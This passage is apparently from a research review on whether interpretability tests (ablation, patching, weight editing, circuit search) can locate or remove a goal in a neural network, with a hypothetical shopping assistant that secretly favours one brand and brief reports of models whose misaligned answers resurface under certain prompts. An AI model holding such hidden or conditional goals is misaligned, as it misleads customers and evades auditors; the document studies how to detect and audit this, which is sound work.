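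Dubiński and colleagues changed the training data instead of removing a direction, so their results don't show whether removal would also suppress these conditional answers. In the closest test, one of Nadaf's edited models began to favour misaligned answers again under a prompt that invited them. That test used only one dose, and the edit had not really removed the subspace.

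## What the tests can show about where a goal or value is

In a network that holds the same goal twice, three inferences that a reader might draw from the maze and misalignment studies can fail. The first is that a part of the network, S, does not carry the goal if removing S leaves the goal in place. The second is that the goal is in S if adding S produces the goal. The third is that the goal is gone if removing S ends the behaviour.

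Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant that ends up favouring the brand Acme, even when another product would suit the customer better. Two components, A and B, each carry a copy of this preference. A is active on every request for advice, while B is active only when the customer mentions a budget. A later component, G, writes the recommendation and picks Acme if it receives the signal from A, B or both.

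| Request | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget mentioned | Acme | Fair advice | Acme | Fair advice |
| Budget mentioned | Acme | Acme | Acme | Fair advice |

### The goal survives a removal

If a researcher tests only requests that mention a budget, the assistant will still recommend Acme without A. This result does not show that A doesn't carry the preference, because A can produce it alone. If the result did rule out A, the same test on B would rule out B too, and neither component would carry the preference.

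The missing experiment is to remove B first, then A. If the recommendations stop only when A is also removed, A carries a copy, since removing an unrelated component after B would change nothing. In a real network, the researcher doesn't know that B exists but can search for components that matter more once A is removed, as conditional co-ablation does.

The goal can also survive because the ablation removed nothing. A sends G the same signal on every request, so mean ablation and resampling leave the preference intact, just as they preserved the constant that Yavuz found in Qwen. This could be common with goals, which presumably vary less from prompt to prompt than facts or names do. Taking the replacement values from the model before fine-tuning avoids this problem.

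### A signal produces the goal

The assistant gave fair advice before the training that gave it the preference. Copying A's output into that earlier version makes it recommend Acme. Writing the same signal into C, which normally handles delivery dates and also feeds G, has the same effect, even though C carries no preference in either version. The experiment shows that G responds to the signal, whichever component supplies it.

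Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a real case of this while studying truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

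Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the optimised edit worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. It often worked just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 heads that they picked at random and edited alone, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

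An optimised edit adds its own information, learned from examples of true and false answers, so its success at a random head doesn't mean that the head encodes truthfulness. It doesn't rule out the original 16 heads either, which kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. To infer from a successful edit at S that the goal or value is there, a researcher would have to show that the model itself writes the signal at S, at about the strength of the edit, and that equally well-tuned edits elsewhere fail. The edits to the maze network were too strong to meet this standard.

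### A removal ends the behaviour

Removing A stops the model from recommending Acme on requests that don't mention a budget. The preference reappears when a customer mentions a budget, much as some versions of GPT-4o seemed aligned until a prompt resembled their training data.

Removing G ends the Acme recommendations on every request but leaves both copies intact. If the assistant also places orders through a component that reads A directly, it will recommend other brands while still ordering Acme. Removing G also damages every other recommendation the assistant makes. Barez and colleagues propose detecting this with a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If removing G damages Acme recommendations and each of three unrelated behaviours equally, its specificity is only 0.25.

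To support the claim that the goal is gone, the researcher needs to try requests designed to bring it out and test other behaviours it would affect. The researcher can also retrain the edited model briefly on a few biased examples. If the preference returns faster than it develops in a model that never had it, the removal was probably incomplete.

The effect of removing part of a model doesn't show what that part computed. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model more accurate. They tested three models on four tasks. For each combination, they chose up to three heads using one set of examples and tested the choice on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

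It would be natural to think that such heads are defective, but Nguyen and colleagues show how successful training can produce them. In a simplified version of their example, a model learns two tasks that share an input, U, which is 1 or −1. The first task should ignore U, and the second should multiply it by 2. The model has to use a single multiplier, t, for both tasks, so the average squared errors are

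first task: t²

second task: (2 − t)².

The sum of the two tasks' errors is smallest at t = 1, where each error is 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their model, training concentrates this compromise in particular heads. Removing these heads sets t to 0, which lowers the first task's error to 0 and raises the second's to 4. A researcher who tested only the first task would conclude that the heads only interfere, although the second task depends on them. It is unknown whether this explains the gains in real language models.

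### Finding a fact and changing it

The difference between where a model stores something and where a researcher can best change it first became prominent in work on facts. Researchers had traced factual recall to particular MLP layers and built methods that successfully edited facts there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the edits worked because tracing had identified the right layers.

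"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. For example, the model should complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain". The researchers used a restore test to locate each fact. They added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and measured how much of that loss was recovered when they restored the clean MLP outputs in five adjacent layers. They then edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, such as "Sweden", and compared the results at nine layers.

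A strong tracing effect did not predict a successful edit. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The editing method worked so well at almost every layer that it left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result for erasure matters most for goals, because it suggests that finding where a model keeps something may not help remove it.

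Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where information about the fact passes through the network, while editing finds where a change will alter the answer.

Later work has found a closer match between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that write by filling in masked words over several steps rather than from left to right. Tracing identified the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, as in ordinary models, and edits at that token worked best. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers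 by trying them.

Edits made at a good location could still fail. Edits with one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but those with longer answers failed much more often in the masked models. Park and Jo had optimised each edit with the whole answer masked, but the model also has to predict the rest of an answer when part of it is already filled in. Including these partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance.

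Other studies are more favourable to localisation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a chosen ability, though its aim was to find the ability by damaging it, not to remove it reliably. Chen and colleagues tracked how circuits shift during further training. They note that, contrary to one of their own findings, studies of editing and unlearning report much better results at localised sites than at random ones. They suspect that the task explains the difference. Factual knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, whose place in a circuit changes little during training, while skills such as copying a sequence depend on attention heads, which shift more.

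### What the evidence leaves open

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) offer a general way to check inferences like these. They want researchers to specify the quantity they claim to know, the interventions they ran, and the explanations that would have given the same results, which together form an "equivalence class". They compare such a class to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

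Suppose the claim is that A can produce the shopping assistant's preference, but the only intervention was to remove A on requests that mention a budget. The assistant still recommends Acme. We would expect this if A and B each have a copy of the preference, but also if only B has one. Removing B instead would distinguish these explanations, because the assistant would keep recommending Acme if A also has a copy and stop if it doesn't.

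If the recommendations continue, B may have been active all along, or it may be a dormant backup that becomes active only when A is missing. Recording B in the intact assistant would show which. Someone who only wants to stop the recommendations doesn't need to know, because removing both components works in either case. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that different uses need different degrees of precision. Steering may need only the group of directions that carries a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying its individual elements.

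They also sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association is a statistical link, such as being able to predict refusals from a layer's activations. An intervention claim concerns what happens, typically on average, when a researcher changes something. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues put necessity at the third level. On their definition, S was necessary on input x₀ if

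output on x₀ with S ablated ≠ actual output on x₀.

Patching guides use "necessary" in a weaker sense. Heimersheim and Nanda call a component necessary if noising it breaks the behaviour over a chosen distribution of prompts, and Barez and colleagues' necessity score is an average. If half of 100 requests mention a budget, removing A stops 50 of the 100 recommendations and gives A a necessity score of 0.5, even though A is fully necessary on half of the requests and unnecessary on the rest. A component whose removal halves the probability of recommending Acme on every request could get the same score.

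Barez and colleagues also measure behavioural coverage, which separates these cases. It is the share of prompts on which an intervention has at least a chosen minimum effect. If the minimum is a fall of 0.3 in the probability of recommending Acme, coverage is 50 per cent for A and 100 per cent for the other component.

A researcher can test necessity on a single input by rerunning the network on that input with S ablated, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug. But Joshi and colleagues add that a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed. Because a layer in Chinchilla can have different direct and total effects, "Would the answer have changed without this layer?" can have two correct answers on the same prompt. They leave open when patching gives a proper counterfactual answer, and recommend testing both noising and denoising as a practical step.

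Joshi and colleagues used language models to rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, to estimate how often papers claim more than their methods support. For 53.5 per cent of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had established. Calling a component "necessary" after an ordinary ablation was one such case. The figure fell to 47 per cent when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and the seven models' ratings agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

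### Two auditors and one network

Loose wording matters more when someone has to rely on the claim. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Describing a circuit would be of little use for this if another competent analyst, using the same tools, would have described an incompatible one.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often that would happen for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Published methods differ in choices such as how they search for a circuit, ablate connections, corrupt prompts and score results. Mahale planned to run all 18,480 compatible combinations of these choices. One search method crashed, leaving 15,840, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominated (early, middle or late) and the circuit's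 size class.

| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs that give different statements |
|---|---|
| The model and the task | 73.2% |
| Also the evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Also the circuit's size instead of the metric, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the analyses, was that a large circuit dominated by early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, from 28 per cent, was that a small circuit dominated by late layers did. Mahale proposes treating evidence as fit to file only if its most common statement reaches a set share of all the defensible analyses. The lowest threshold in the study was 80 per cent, so this evidence would not qualify.

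*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests the objection that circuits can look different and still do the same job. To test this, Mahale compared the circuits' answers sentence by sentence and found that the circuits were not interchangeable. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy would agree almost as often by chance.

Some of the disagreement comes from circuits that an auditor should have rejected. A third of them had only ten edges, and the least accurate circuits did about as well as guessing, so requiring a good score on the keep test would have removed many. Circuits of 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement, but so did random sets of edges of the same size. Across all sizes, the circuits Mahale found were more consistent than random circuits of equal size, which disagreed on the dominant layers 38 per cent of the time. The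 study covers one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not yet been run.

Analysts can also agree and still be wrong. If they all used a search like ACDC on requests that mention a budget, and tested A first, their statements would agree, but every statement would omit A.

### Three views of what an explanation is for

Some researchers think an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls behaviour. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to their final aim, and judge methods by the results. The work on facts gives this view some support. Hase and colleagues did better when they chose a layer by how well editing it had worked than when they chose it by tracing, and Park and Jo also chose theirs by editing results.

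Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. With A removed, the shopping assistant passes any test that never mentions a budget. A pragmatist can add requests that mention one, but has to think of them first, and knowing about B would prompt the idea. For a low-stakes product, it may be cheaper to fix the problem when a customer finds it, but waiting is a poor plan for a goal that a model might act on only once, in a situation that nobody tested.

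When an explanation is used for oversight, someone who did not carry out the analysis has to be able to check it. This doesn't always require a unique answer. If one auditor reports component A and another reports component B, each has found a circuit that passes the keep test, but both reports are incomplete. The auditors could agree on a fuller statement, that either component is enough when the customer mentions a budget and that removing both ended the preference on every request tested. This narrows down where the preference is without choosing between the copies, but it could miss a third copy that neither auditor's requests would activate.

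A goal may also have no location smaller than the whole system. For example, a different assistant might have a component that favours whichever brand is most familiar, and its training text might have mentioned Acme most. Removing that component would stop the recommendations, but the component contains nothing about Acme and would favour another brand if the training text had mentioned that brand more. The preference for Acme comes from a general tendency together with what the assistant learned from its training text. The box-pushing agent's preference for short routes seems to be a real example.

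Failing to find a location is weak evidence for this view, because the search would also fail if the model held two copies of the goal. A successful prediction based on how the parts interact would be better evidence. For example, if further training on text about a rival brand made the assistant switch to that brand, the result would support the familiarity explanation over a stored preference for Acme. Removal tests could still narrow down which parts the goal depends on, by showing that it needs the familiarity component and the brand memories but not the component for delivery dates.

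### Tests for each kind of claim

The table lists the evidence that each claim about a goal would need, along with a weaker result that researchers could mistake for it.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| S contains information about the goal | Predict the goal from S's activations on new inputs | Accurate prediction on the inputs used to build the predictor |
| S affects the behaviour on these prompts | Ablate S with several replacement values, and compare with random sets of the same size and type | A correlation between S and the behaviour |
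| S was necessary on this input | Ablate S on that input and specify which later components may respond | An average drop over many prompts |
| S can produce the behaviour without another copy | Keep S and replace the other components' outputs with values from a model or input without the goal | Steering with a strong artificial signal |
| The model normally carries the goal in S | Show that S's signal changes with the goal, that it works at natural strength, and that removing S matters once other copies are gone | A successful edit at S |
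| S is the only location | Remove S on varied prompts, and check that other behaviours with the same inputs and outputs survive | One circuit that passes a keep test |
| The goal is gone | Try prompts designed to bring it out, test other behaviours it would affect, and compare retraining speed with a model that never had the goal | Good behaviour on the original prompts |
| The goal has no smaller location | Show that smaller sets fail keep tests, and predict new behaviour from how the parts interact | A search that finds nothing |
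| Another analyst would reach the same answer | Repeat the analysis with other defensible methods and report every answer | The same method with a new random seed |
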